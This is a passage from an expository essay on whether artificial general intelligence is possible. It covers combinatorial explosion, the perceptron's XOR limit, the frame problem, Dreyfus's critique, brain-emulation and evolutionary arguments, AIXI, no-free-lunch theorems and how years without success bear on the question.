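| 2 | 1,225 |
| 4 | 1.5 million |
| 6 | 1.8 billion |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 80 (a full game) | about 10¹²³ |

This growth is called combinatorial explosion. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer a thousand times as fast can look only about two moves further ahead in the same time.

In 1972 the applied mathematician James Lighthill spent two months surveying AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university science. The council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill wrote that one general cause of the field's disappointments was that researchers had failed to appreciate combinatorial explosion. In theorem proving, the explosion quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster machines. Programs that learned to recognise words from many speakers could handle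 only tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits.

Lighthill found that the programs that did work contained a great deal of human knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which works out the structure of a molecule from measurements of its fragments. He considered a general-purpose problem solver "as remote as ever". He thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems with a large store of knowledge before 2000, and he declined to speculate about what would come later. His forecast was right, unlike Simon's, but he did not claim that such systems were impossible. His report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

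McCarthy replied that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning. They used the word "heuristic" for any device that reduces it, although he conceded that some of them had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics. One such device for games, alpha-beta pruning, does not sacrifice accuracy. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees a draw. If it then finds that the opponent has a winning reply to another move, it can reject that move without examining the remaining replies. When the program examines the best moves first, a ten-move search has to evaluate about 105 million final positions instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁵.

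The number still grows exponentially, so nobody can play perfect chess by searching every possible game. Deep Blue beat the world champion without playing perfectly, by combining pruning with very fast hardware, and AlphaGo later used neural networks to select the moves worth exploring. Combinatorial explosion therefore limits programs only when they must search exhaustively, whatever the machine. Progress was still slower than McCarthy hoped, and he lost a £250 bet that a chess program would improve enough by 1978.

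### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

One school of AI used search and logic. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus contrast it with another school that took learning, rather than problem solving, as its model of intelligence. Frank Rosenblatt, a leading member of the learning school, developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. It learns by adjusting its weights after each mistake.

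Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed these devices in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The best-known limit concerns exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. To compute exclusive-or, a perceptron must satisfy four conditions:

1. For inputs 0 and 0, the output is 0, so 0 ≤ t.
2. For inputs 1 and 0, the output is 1, so w₁ > t.
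3. For inputs 0 and 1, the output is 1, so w₂ > t.
4. For inputs 1 and 1, the output is 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Conditions 2 and 3 imply that w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts condition 4, so no choice of weights works, however long the training lasts.

A second layer removes the limit. Unit A outputs 1 if the sum of the inputs exceeds 0.5, so it detects that at least one input is 1. Unit B outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 1.5, so it detects that both are. A final unit that outputs 1 when A − B exceeds 0.5 computes exclusive-or.

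Minsky and Papert knew that additional layers could do more, but suspected that studying them would be unproductive. Rosenblatt's learning rule adjusts only one layer, and nobody had a good way to work out which weights in earlier layers had caused an error. Backpropagation later solved this problem. It replaces the sudden jump at the threshold with a smooth curve, so that researchers can use calculus to work out how much a small change to a weight in any layer would alter the final error. Several people found versions of the method, and it became popular in 1986 when David Rumelhart and his colleagues used it to train multilayer networks. According to Dreyfus, their group's two-volume book on neural networks had 6,000 orders waiting the day it went on sale.

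The theorem about single-layer networks still holds, but it does not apply to modern networks, which have other proven limits.

### The frame problem

Researchers who used logic had a different difficulty. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program to decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a plan would achieve its goal. In one of their examples, a person who has a telephone looks up a number and dials it. To prove that this plan works, the program needs a rule that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Logic alone does not guarantee this, because it allows an action to change anything.

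The program needs similar rules specifying that looking up a number doesn't change the colour of the walls or the day of the week. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, there are 100,000 combinations, and nearly all of them need a rule specifying that the action leaves the fact unchanged. The frame problem, in its original form, is how to express what stays the same without writing out every rule.

An obvious solution is to assume that facts stay the same unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This requires non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. McCarthy (1985) considered the narrow problem "essentially solved" by this approach. The next year, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott used an example to show that it was harder than it looked. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. The sensible conclusion is that the victim dies, but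 it is also possible that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and the victim survived. One fact changes in each version, so preferring the fewest changes does not favour the sensible conclusion.

In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a neater solution for many such cases. For each kind of fact, the programmer writes one rule covering every action, so a thousand facts require about a thousand rules. For example, the caller has a telephone after an action if the action provided one, or if the caller already had one and the action did not take it away. This works if someone can list every action that affects each fact, which is practical for a warehouse but not for everyday life.

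"Frame problem" also came to mean a much broader question, of how a mind finds the few things it knows that are relevant to a new situation. Fodor had this broader problem in mind. Reiter's rules do not solve it, and no one has proved that software cannot solve it. A language model has no list of axioms to search, and it can usually tell that looking up a number leaves the telephone where it was, so the need for explicit rules about everything that stays the same was a problem for one method of programming. A language model can still overlook something relevant, as people do.

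### Dreyfus and his critics

Dreyfus thought that such difficulties came from a basic mistake about intelligence. The RAND Corporation, the research organisation that employed Newell, had recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart to evaluate its AI work, according to Brey (2001). In the resulting 1965 paper, Dreyfus described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Machine translation clearly followed this pattern. Researchers built a mechanical dictionary in 1954, and American government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without obtaining good translations.

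Dreyfus argued that people do three things that digital computers cannot: use a vague background awareness to direct their attention, distinguish what is essential from what is not, and tolerate ambiguity. In chess, for example, whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking and whether a forced mate is possible, but those facts depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. He concluded that a program with simple definitions would play crudely, while one that tried to define everything fully would run into circular definitions.

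He therefore rejected the idea that all intelligent tasks lie on a single scale of difficulty. He thought computers could handle rote association and simple formal systems, such as logic and draughts, but would make only limited progress on complex formal systems such as chess, and none on informal activities such as understanding ordinary language. Success at draughts would then be no more a step towards understanding English than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits this objection to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who called the error the "first step fallacy".

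Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, two AI researchers, had written that no argument or theorem showed an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus answered by rewriting their sentence as if an alchemist had said it about turning lead into gold. This is a fair warning about the two-part claim, because a particular line of research may lead nowhere even if nothing forbids AGI. But as Dreyfus himself noted, people did eventually make gold from lead, once they worked on the atomic nucleus instead of using the alchemists' methods.

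*What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) gives more weight to the body. Dreyfus argued that people find their surroundings already meaningful because they have bodies and have learned to cope with the world, whereas a computer has to assemble meaning from isolated facts. He had no objection in principle to an artificial agent with a body if its components were sufficiently like those of a human being, but he objected to building one with a digital computer.

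Papert had already written a furious reply to the earlier paper, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He argued that Dreyfus's most serious error was to conclude from the failure of one algorithm that a problem was unsolvable. He also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the 1950s, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity could do. Papert added that a machine had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press.

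Papert was less convincing on the first-step fallacy itself. He said that AI, like aviation, had matured from building whole machines to studying specific technical problems, a shift that an outsider could mistake for stagnation. A healthy field may develop this way, but that does not show that the solutions will together produce general intelligence.

### From SHRDLU to the Fifth Generation

In the following decades, researchers tested whether methods that worked in a small domain would work more widely. In 1971 Terry Winograd completed SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations about blocks on an imaginary table. If there were three pyramids and the user told it to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. The program could also work out what the word "it" referred to and record that the user owned a particular block.

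Minsky and Papert called such a domain a micro-world. They admitted that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world, but they hoped to build many micro-worlds and extend them. They thought the knowledge behind an ordinary conversation between children was large but not endless. SHRDLU's treatment of ownership shows why extending a micro-world was difficult. Simon pointed out that the program merely attached the label "owned" to a block. It had no information about how people come to own things, or why moving someone else's property might matter. Attempts to extend SHRDLU had little success, and Winograd later described the programs of that period as "brittle".

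Expert systems avoided the problem by keeping to narrow subjects. Their makers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, had several hundred rules about infections. In one evaluation, outside experts rated its treatment choices for meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford's own specialists. But in 1984 McCarthy noted that, for a patient with cholera, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of antibiotics and nothing else. The antibiotics would kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would have died of dehydration. MYCIN's rules didn't cover what happens to patients over time.

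In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to supply the missing common sense by writing down millions of facts that people take for granted, such as that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too. He wanted Cyc to learn from reading books, so it would have to understand passages like "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." People know immediately that Mary wanted the dog, but if the second sentence were "She smashed it", they would take "it" to mean the window.

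Lenat gave Cyc a 60% chance of success, but Dreyfus predicted that it would fail. Dreyfus argued that people usually find relevant knowledge more easily as they learn more about a subject, while a program that searches through facts slows down as the facts accumulate. Lenat acknowledged the slowdown and planned to add knowledge about which facts to ignore. His team entered tens of millions of statements over nearly four decades, and Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never became able to educate itself by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would.

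Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to address a different bottleneck, the speed of logical deduction. Its engineers designed computers with many processors working in parallel, which they hoped would converse in ordinary language and draw on large stores of knowledge. The project cost more than 50 billion yen and produced working parallel machines, but it had not achieved its broader goals when it wound down in the early 1990s. Ordinary commercial computers had improved so quickly that there was little demand for special hardware, and faster deduction did not supply the knowledge that programs lacked.

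This record supports Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI, the approach that represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules. But his early claim was about all digital computers, and later evidence goes against it. Digital computers now play chess better than any human, translate well enough for daily use and easily interpret sentences like the one about Mary and the dog. The advances in language came from neural networks, which learn from examples and run on digital hardware.

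By 1992 Dreyfus had narrowed his criticism to symbolic AI. He acknowledged that no one had proved even this approach impossible, though he saw no reason to think it could succeed. He welcomed neural networks as an alternative, but asked whether their successes would generalise any better than those of the 1960s.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Lighthill had noticed the same thing in 1972, when programs could prove theorems but needed a great deal of computer time to tell everyday objects apart. Even the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn was extremely hard to engineer.

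Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make these abilities very efficient. They feel easy because the work is unconscious. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it. The explanation is plausible for vision and movement, but it can't be complete, because language also evolved recently and programmers failed for decades to get computers to handle it. Language does resemble vision in that people use both without being able to state the rules they follow.

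The paradox describes which tasks were difficult for hand-written programs, and it doesn't imply that any task is impossible. Networks that learn from many examples have since made recognising objects much easier. Robots have been slower to improve at skilled physical work, partly because they have far less data to learn from. This slower progress matters more for definitions of AGI that include physical work than for those that cover only cognition.

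### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rules tell the man which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man does not understand Chinese, although he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program. A common reply is that the whole system, including the rules and the room, understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and he would still not understand Chinese. Whoever is right, the argument places no limit on a program's performance, because it assumes from the start that the answers are perfect. It is nevertheless often mistaken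 for a claim about what computers can do.

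## The case that no barrier exists, 1985 to 2012

The failed programs of the early decades showed that particular methods did not work, but left open whether any method could. From the 1980s on, physicists, philosophers and computer scientists gave reasons to think that one could. Some started from the physics of the brain, others from evolution or a mathematical definition of intelligence. Even if all these arguments succeed, they establish only that AGI is possible, not when it will arrive, which method will produce it or what it will cost.

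### The simulation argument

The Church-Turing thesis implies that a computer could imitate a brain only when combined with a premise about physics. The physicist David Deutsch supplied one in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). His principle is that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A simulation is perfect if every experiment on the computer gives the same results, with the same probabilities, as the matching experiment on the system. A machine operates by finite means if it follows a finite rule and only a finite part of it changes at each step.

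Applied to the brain, a slightly weaker version of the principle gives this argument:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone likes.
3. A close enough simulation of a brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would be as intelligent as the brain.
4. Therefore some program has human-level general intelligence.

Premise 2 says "as closely as anyone likes" because an ordinary Turing machine cannot always simulate a system perfectly. In classical physics, quantities such as position vary continuously, so a system has more possible states than there are finite inputs to describe them. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer and showed that it can perfectly simulate any realistic system with a finite-dimensional state space, roughly one with a finite number of distinguishable states. Real objects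 probably qualify. Research on black holes suggests that whatever fits inside a surface of area A has at most e^(Ac³/4ħG) distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, ħ is Planck's reduced constant and G is the gravitational constant. For a surface just large enough to enclose a brain, labelling one of those states would take about 10⁶⁸ binary digits. This number is finite, which is all the principle requires, but far too large to be of practical use.

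The argument does not depend on quantum hardware. A Turing machine can compute every function of whole numbers that Deutsch's machine can. An ordinary computer can also work out the probabilities of the quantum machine's results by multiplying large tables of numbers, although this may take exponentially longer. So even if brains used known kinds of quantum effects, a digital computer could imitate them, but perhaps much too slowly to be useful.

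Deutsch treated his principle as a claim about nature, with the same standing as the laws of thermodynamics, and left open whether it was true. A well-confirmed theory that allowed some device to solve the halting problem would refute it. Penrose expects future physics to contain something non-computable, but no established theory does. Premise 2 is therefore a well-supported conjecture, not a theorem. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject the argument built on it.

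Someone could deny premise 1 by holding that a non-physical mind influences the brain. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls this perhaps the most important remaining objection, although he sees little evidence for it.

One objection to premise 3 is chaos, the tendency of tiny differences to grow until two nearly identical systems behave quite differently. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the Oxford researchers Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) note that even three connected neurons can be chaotic, so a simulated brain would soon diverge from the original. They reply that real brains are noisy, so the simulation only has to behave as the original might have with slightly different noise. For example, a simulated physicist could give a different lecture from the real one and still be a physicist.

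The conclusion is only that a suitable program exists. It might be one that nobody could ever find, or that no machine could run in a reasonable time.

### What brain emulation would require

Sandberg and Bostrom tried to turn the simulation argument into an engineering plan, drawing on a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, convert the scan into a model of its parts and connections, and run the model on a computer with a simulated body. They would need to know how each part responds to its neighbours, but would not need to understand how intelligence arises.

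The plan depends on the brain having what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, only average effects matter. Computers have this property, so a programmer can imitate an old computer on a new one by copying what happens to the bits and ignoring the electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies affect large ones. Nobody knew at what level, if any, the brain has it, so the roadmap gives estimates for several levels. The years are forecasts from 2008 of when a million dollars would buy enough processing power to run the model in real time. The earlier year is based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later one on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

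| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Forecast years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 to 2023 |
| Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 to 2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 to 2087 |
| States and locations of proteins | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2063 to 2119 |
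| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 to 2201 |

The last row shows how such estimates work. A brain contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and updating each one 10¹⁵ times a second, at about 1,000 operations per update, takes 10⁴³ operations per second. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 10²⁸. Most people at the workshop expected the right level of detail to be between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of small molecules, but estimates within that range still differ by a factor of ten million.

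The forecasts cover only hardware. A supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, but nobody had a scan of a human brain to run on it. The workshop thought a scan would need to record details about 5 nanometres across, in slices 50 nanometres thick, throughout the brain. Even a complete wiring diagram may not be enough. In 1986 biologists published one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. More than twenty years later, computers were easily fast enough to simulate so few neurons, but nobody had produced a faithful emulation of the worm, partly because the diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts.

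If brains could not be simulated accurately at any manageable level of detail, emulation might be possible in principle but hopeless in practice. That would not count against other routes to AGI, which need not copy a brain.

### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers also gives an argument that does not depend on copying anything:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
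2. If evolution did this, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something stops them, people will produce human-level AI before long.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. The things that might stop people include disasters, deliberate bans and lack of interest. He supports premise 2 by pointing out that evolution has no foresight, whereas engineers can plan. Moravec had made a similar case in 1976, comparing AI with flight, which birds and insects achieved long before people did.

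Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat more than one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Those figures were his judgement and do not follow from the argument. He thought the main bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine two ways of supporting premise 2. One supposes that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, most of them in insects and other small animals. To repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to simulate all of these neurons a billion times faster than real time. With a very simple neuron model that takes 1,000 operations per second, this would require 10³⁷ operations per second. Their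 full range runs from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, with the highest figure based on the most detailed neuron models they consider. The fastest computer at the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Engineers could avoid much of this computation. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the savings would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, so this version of the argument doesn't establish that the computation will ever be feasible.

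The other version of the argument does not depend on a particular method. The argument is that evolution, a blind search, found intelligence, so intelligence cannot be extraordinarily hard to find, and clever engineers should find it too. This assumes that evolution did not depend on extraordinary luck.

### Why success on Earth proves less than it seems to

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, simple nervous systems improve smoothly to human-level intelligence on most planets with life. In the other, they do so on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, because observers can only see cases in which the process that produces observers has worked.

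The right conclusion depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. A woman who knows all this finds that she is in room 7. According to the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the group that exists. Everybody is in rooms 1 to 10 after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence for the outcome with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she looks at her room number, and the two effects then cancel, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

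Under the self-indication assumption, human existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution produces far more observers. The assumption favours easy evolution over hard evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence. It also implies that the universe certainly contains infinitely many observers like us if there is any chance that it does. An argument for AGI that rests on the self-indication assumption will persuade few people who do not already accept that assumption.

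Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, but other facts about evolution can be. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, are also inventive. One named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The selection effect cannot explain these cases, because humans would exist whether or not octopuses and crows were clever. The cases are therefore evidence that evolution can get from simple nervous systems to flexible learning without much luck. They do not show that it was easy to evolve nervous systems in the first place, or to take the final step to human-level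 intelligence.

The timing of evolution gives mixed evidence. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion years. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this late arrival suggests intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, it would probably have appeared much earlier. The time it typically needs to evolve is unrelated to the time a star like the Sun allows, so it would be a coincidence if the two were about equal. Intelligence therefore probably takes far longer to evolve than such a star allows, and Earth was lucky.

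The same facts limit how much luck Earth could have needed. Call a step "hard" if it would usually take longer than a planet's whole habitable period. On the rare planets that complete every hard step in time, the steps fall at roughly random moments in that period. Humans arrived about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. With n hard steps, the chance that all of them fall in the first 80% is 0.8ⁿ, which is 21% for seven steps and about 1% for twenty. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely. The model also implies that at most one occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor.

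Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without crippling it. It affects only estimates of how difficult intelligence is to produce. Even if evolution succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it did succeed here, so physical law permits general intelligence. Concluding that software can have it too still requires the simulation argument or something like it.

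### P, NP and the origin of minds

A sceptic might accept that minds are physical and still hold that producing one is intractable. According to Guerzhoy, such a sceptic must accept either that P equals NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Only a few specialists doubt that P and NP differ, but Guerzhoy thinks siding with them is clearly more reasonable than believing in such an unlikely event.

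That conclusion is premature, because Guerzhoy himself mentions that a selection effect might explain such an event. If the universe contains enough planets, an event with a tiny chance of happening on each will happen somewhere, and only the planets where it happened will have anyone to wonder about it.

It is also possible that the general problem is intractable but evolution faced an easy enough instance of it. Perhaps a planet can produce human-level minds in billions of years, but not vastly more capable ones. In that case, P and NP could differ without evolution having needed a miracle to produce human minds.

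The dilemma therefore does not prove that building minds is tractable, but anyone who claims it is intractable needs to explain how minds arose on Earth. If the explanation is luck, engineers searching blindly would have little hope. But engineers have billions of working brains to study, which evolution lacked.

### A formula for general intelligence

Shane Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, tried to give an exact definition of "general intelligence", which might otherwise seem too vague an idea for a program to satisfy. They define intelligence informally as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the formal version, an environment sends an agent an observation and a numerical reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one simple environment, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it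 receives a dollar whenever it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, it has to learn this from experience.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the measure as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into a next action.
- μ is one environment, such as the coin game or chess.
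- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the final score. Each extra digit of complexity halves the weight.
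- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all equal weight. They gave simpler environments more weight, which rewards agents that follow Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The resulting measure fits the ordinary distinction between narrow and general systems. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. An agent that only remembers which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher, although it would be terrible at chess.

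A serious weakness of the measure is that K depends on which universal machine serves as the standard, just as the length of a program depends on its language. Suppose that on some machine the single digit 0 describes chess, while every other description begins with a 1 followed by a hundred wasted digits. Chess then has a weight of ½, and all the other environments together count for almost nothing, so Deep Blue would be rated highly intelligent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a suitable choice of machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any one environment. Legg and Hutter answer that the differences between reasonable machines are small, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

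Even with a sensible machine, simple environments dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but that performance on the rest almost completely determines the result. The formula therefore shows that a consistent definition of general intelligence is possible, but it does not single out the kind of generality that people have.

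### AIXI and what it would cost

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could have generated its experience so far and gives shorter programs more weight, again halving the weight for each additional digit. It uses these programs to predict all the possible futures after each action, assuming it will choose the best action at every later step, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

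No computer can run AIXI, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Suppose some program could work out the complexity of any string of digits. A programmer could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million. The search program would need far fewer than a million digits, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program that short can print. Running every short program to see what it prints does not help, because some never stop, and the halting problem prevents anyone from identifying all of those in advance.

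Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l binary digits long and allows each of them t steps per action. Each program must recommend an action and estimate the reward it will obtain, and AIXItl accepts only programs that it can prove never overestimate. It then follows the one with the highest estimate. It does at least as well, by this standard, as any other agent within the same limits that can meet the same condition. Combined with the simulation argument, this suggests a way to reach AGI without any insight into intelligence:

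1. Some program of at most l digits, using at most t steps per action, has human-level general intelligence.
2. AIXItl, with the same l and t, does at least as well as that program.
3. Therefore AIXItl has at least human-level general intelligence.

Premise 2 holds only if the program comes with a suitable proof about its own estimates, and a simulated brain probably would not. The amount of computation is a much greater obstacle. AIXItl starts with an enormous search for proofs, and then needs roughly t × 2ˡ steps for every action, because there are about 2ˡ programs of up to l binary digits. With l = 100, about twelve typed characters, there are some 10³⁰ programs to run. The roadmap's model of individual neurons firing takes up 8,000 terabytes, or 6.4 × 10¹⁶ binary digits. If the program were that long, the number of candidates would have about 19 million billion decimal digits.

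Researchers have built practical approximations of AIXI, as Bennett notes, but they are far weaker. One that Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011 learned noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a restricted version of Pac-Man without being given the rules. The same program learned each game, which is a modest kind of generality.

The fact that AIXI is uncomputable does not rule out AGI in software, because people are not perfect agents either. A program could leave infinitely many possible explanations unconsidered and still match a human.

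### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which seem to undermine the idea of a general learner. Every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen when its results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Suppose a program sees the first three digits of a four-digit binary string and has to predict the last. Each beginning, such as 111, can be followed by either 0 or 1, so any prediction rule is right for exactly 8 of the 16 possible strings.

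The theorems are correct, but the equal weighting makes them largely irrelevant to AGI. Most long strings have no pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. An average over all strings therefore mainly measures performance on noise, where no learner can succeed. The world people live in does have patterns. Objects fall today as they did yesterday, and most animals that look like dogs behave like dogs. Under weights that favour patterns, such as those of Legg and Hutter, some agents do much better than others.

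A learner does need an inductive bias that suits its world. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the position in the series, also fits the first four numbers, and it gives 58 as the fifth. Nothing in the data rules out 58, and people reject it because they prefer simpler rules. The theorems apply to human brains as much as to software, and brains cope because their biases fit their surroundings well enough. Engineers have to give a program biases that fit its surroundings too, and the theorems do not imply that such biases are hard to find.

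## What years without success say about the future, 1994 to 2026

Even if physics permits AGI, its long absence needs an explanation. By 2026, seventy years had passed since the Dartmouth workshop without a conclusive demonstration of AGI. Perhaps an undiscovered limit prevents it, or perhaps the problem is hard and researchers have needed more time, better ideas or faster computers. The years without success are evidence on this question, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely success would have been in those years if no such limit existed.

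### When absence counts as evidence

If finding something would raise a person's confidence in a hypothesis, then looking for it and failing must lower that confidence at least a little. Otherwise the search could raise confidence but never lower it. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false if taken literally.

The effect may be tiny, however. According to the law of likelihood, a principle from the philosophy of statistics, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For example, if two species have a common ancestor, intermediate animals once existed, but very few animals leave fossils. Suppose a dig has a 2% chance of finding an intermediate fossil if the species have a common ancestor, and no chance if they do not. The probability of finding nothing is then 98% with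 a common ancestor and 100% without one. The ratio is 1.02, so an empty dig is almost no evidence against a common ancestor.

A year without AGI counts against its possibility only to the extent that success was likely that year. The lack of AGI in 1850 is not evidence of a software barrier, because there were no computers to run the software.

Researchers who study the distant past often count a lack of evidence against a hypothesis even when they had little chance of finding any. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer defends this practice because it leads scientists to investigate the assumptions surrounding the hypothesis. This helps them decide what to study next, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence itself. The defense applies to AGI, where the assumption that most needs investigating is that earlier researchers had the means to succeed.

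### The letter in the desk

Failure can affect long-term and short-term hopes differently. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter in a desk with eight drawers. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put the letter in the desk, and if so, it is equally likely to be in any drawer. Each drawer therefore has a 10% chance of containing it, and the remaining 20% can be treated as two more equally likely places outside the desk. After four empty drawers, six places remain and four of them are drawers. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 4/6, or about 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 1/6, or about 17%.

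| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

With each empty drawer, the searcher should become less confident that the letter is in the desk, but more hopeful about the next drawer. A searcher who began certain that the letter was in the desk would learn nothing from the empty drawers about whether it is there. Falk and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who deduces that a pearl is inside one of six plaster busts and stays sure of it as he smashes them one by one. Likewise, someone who gives a barrier to AGI zero probability will never change their mind, however many years pass without AGI.

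AI researchers have no complete list of possible methods to work through. They keep inventing new ones, and no one knows how many they would have to try. Failures can therefore lower the chance of success soon, as well as the chance of eventual success. If the list were short and complete, each failure would make the next method more promising.

### A barrier, or just a hard problem?

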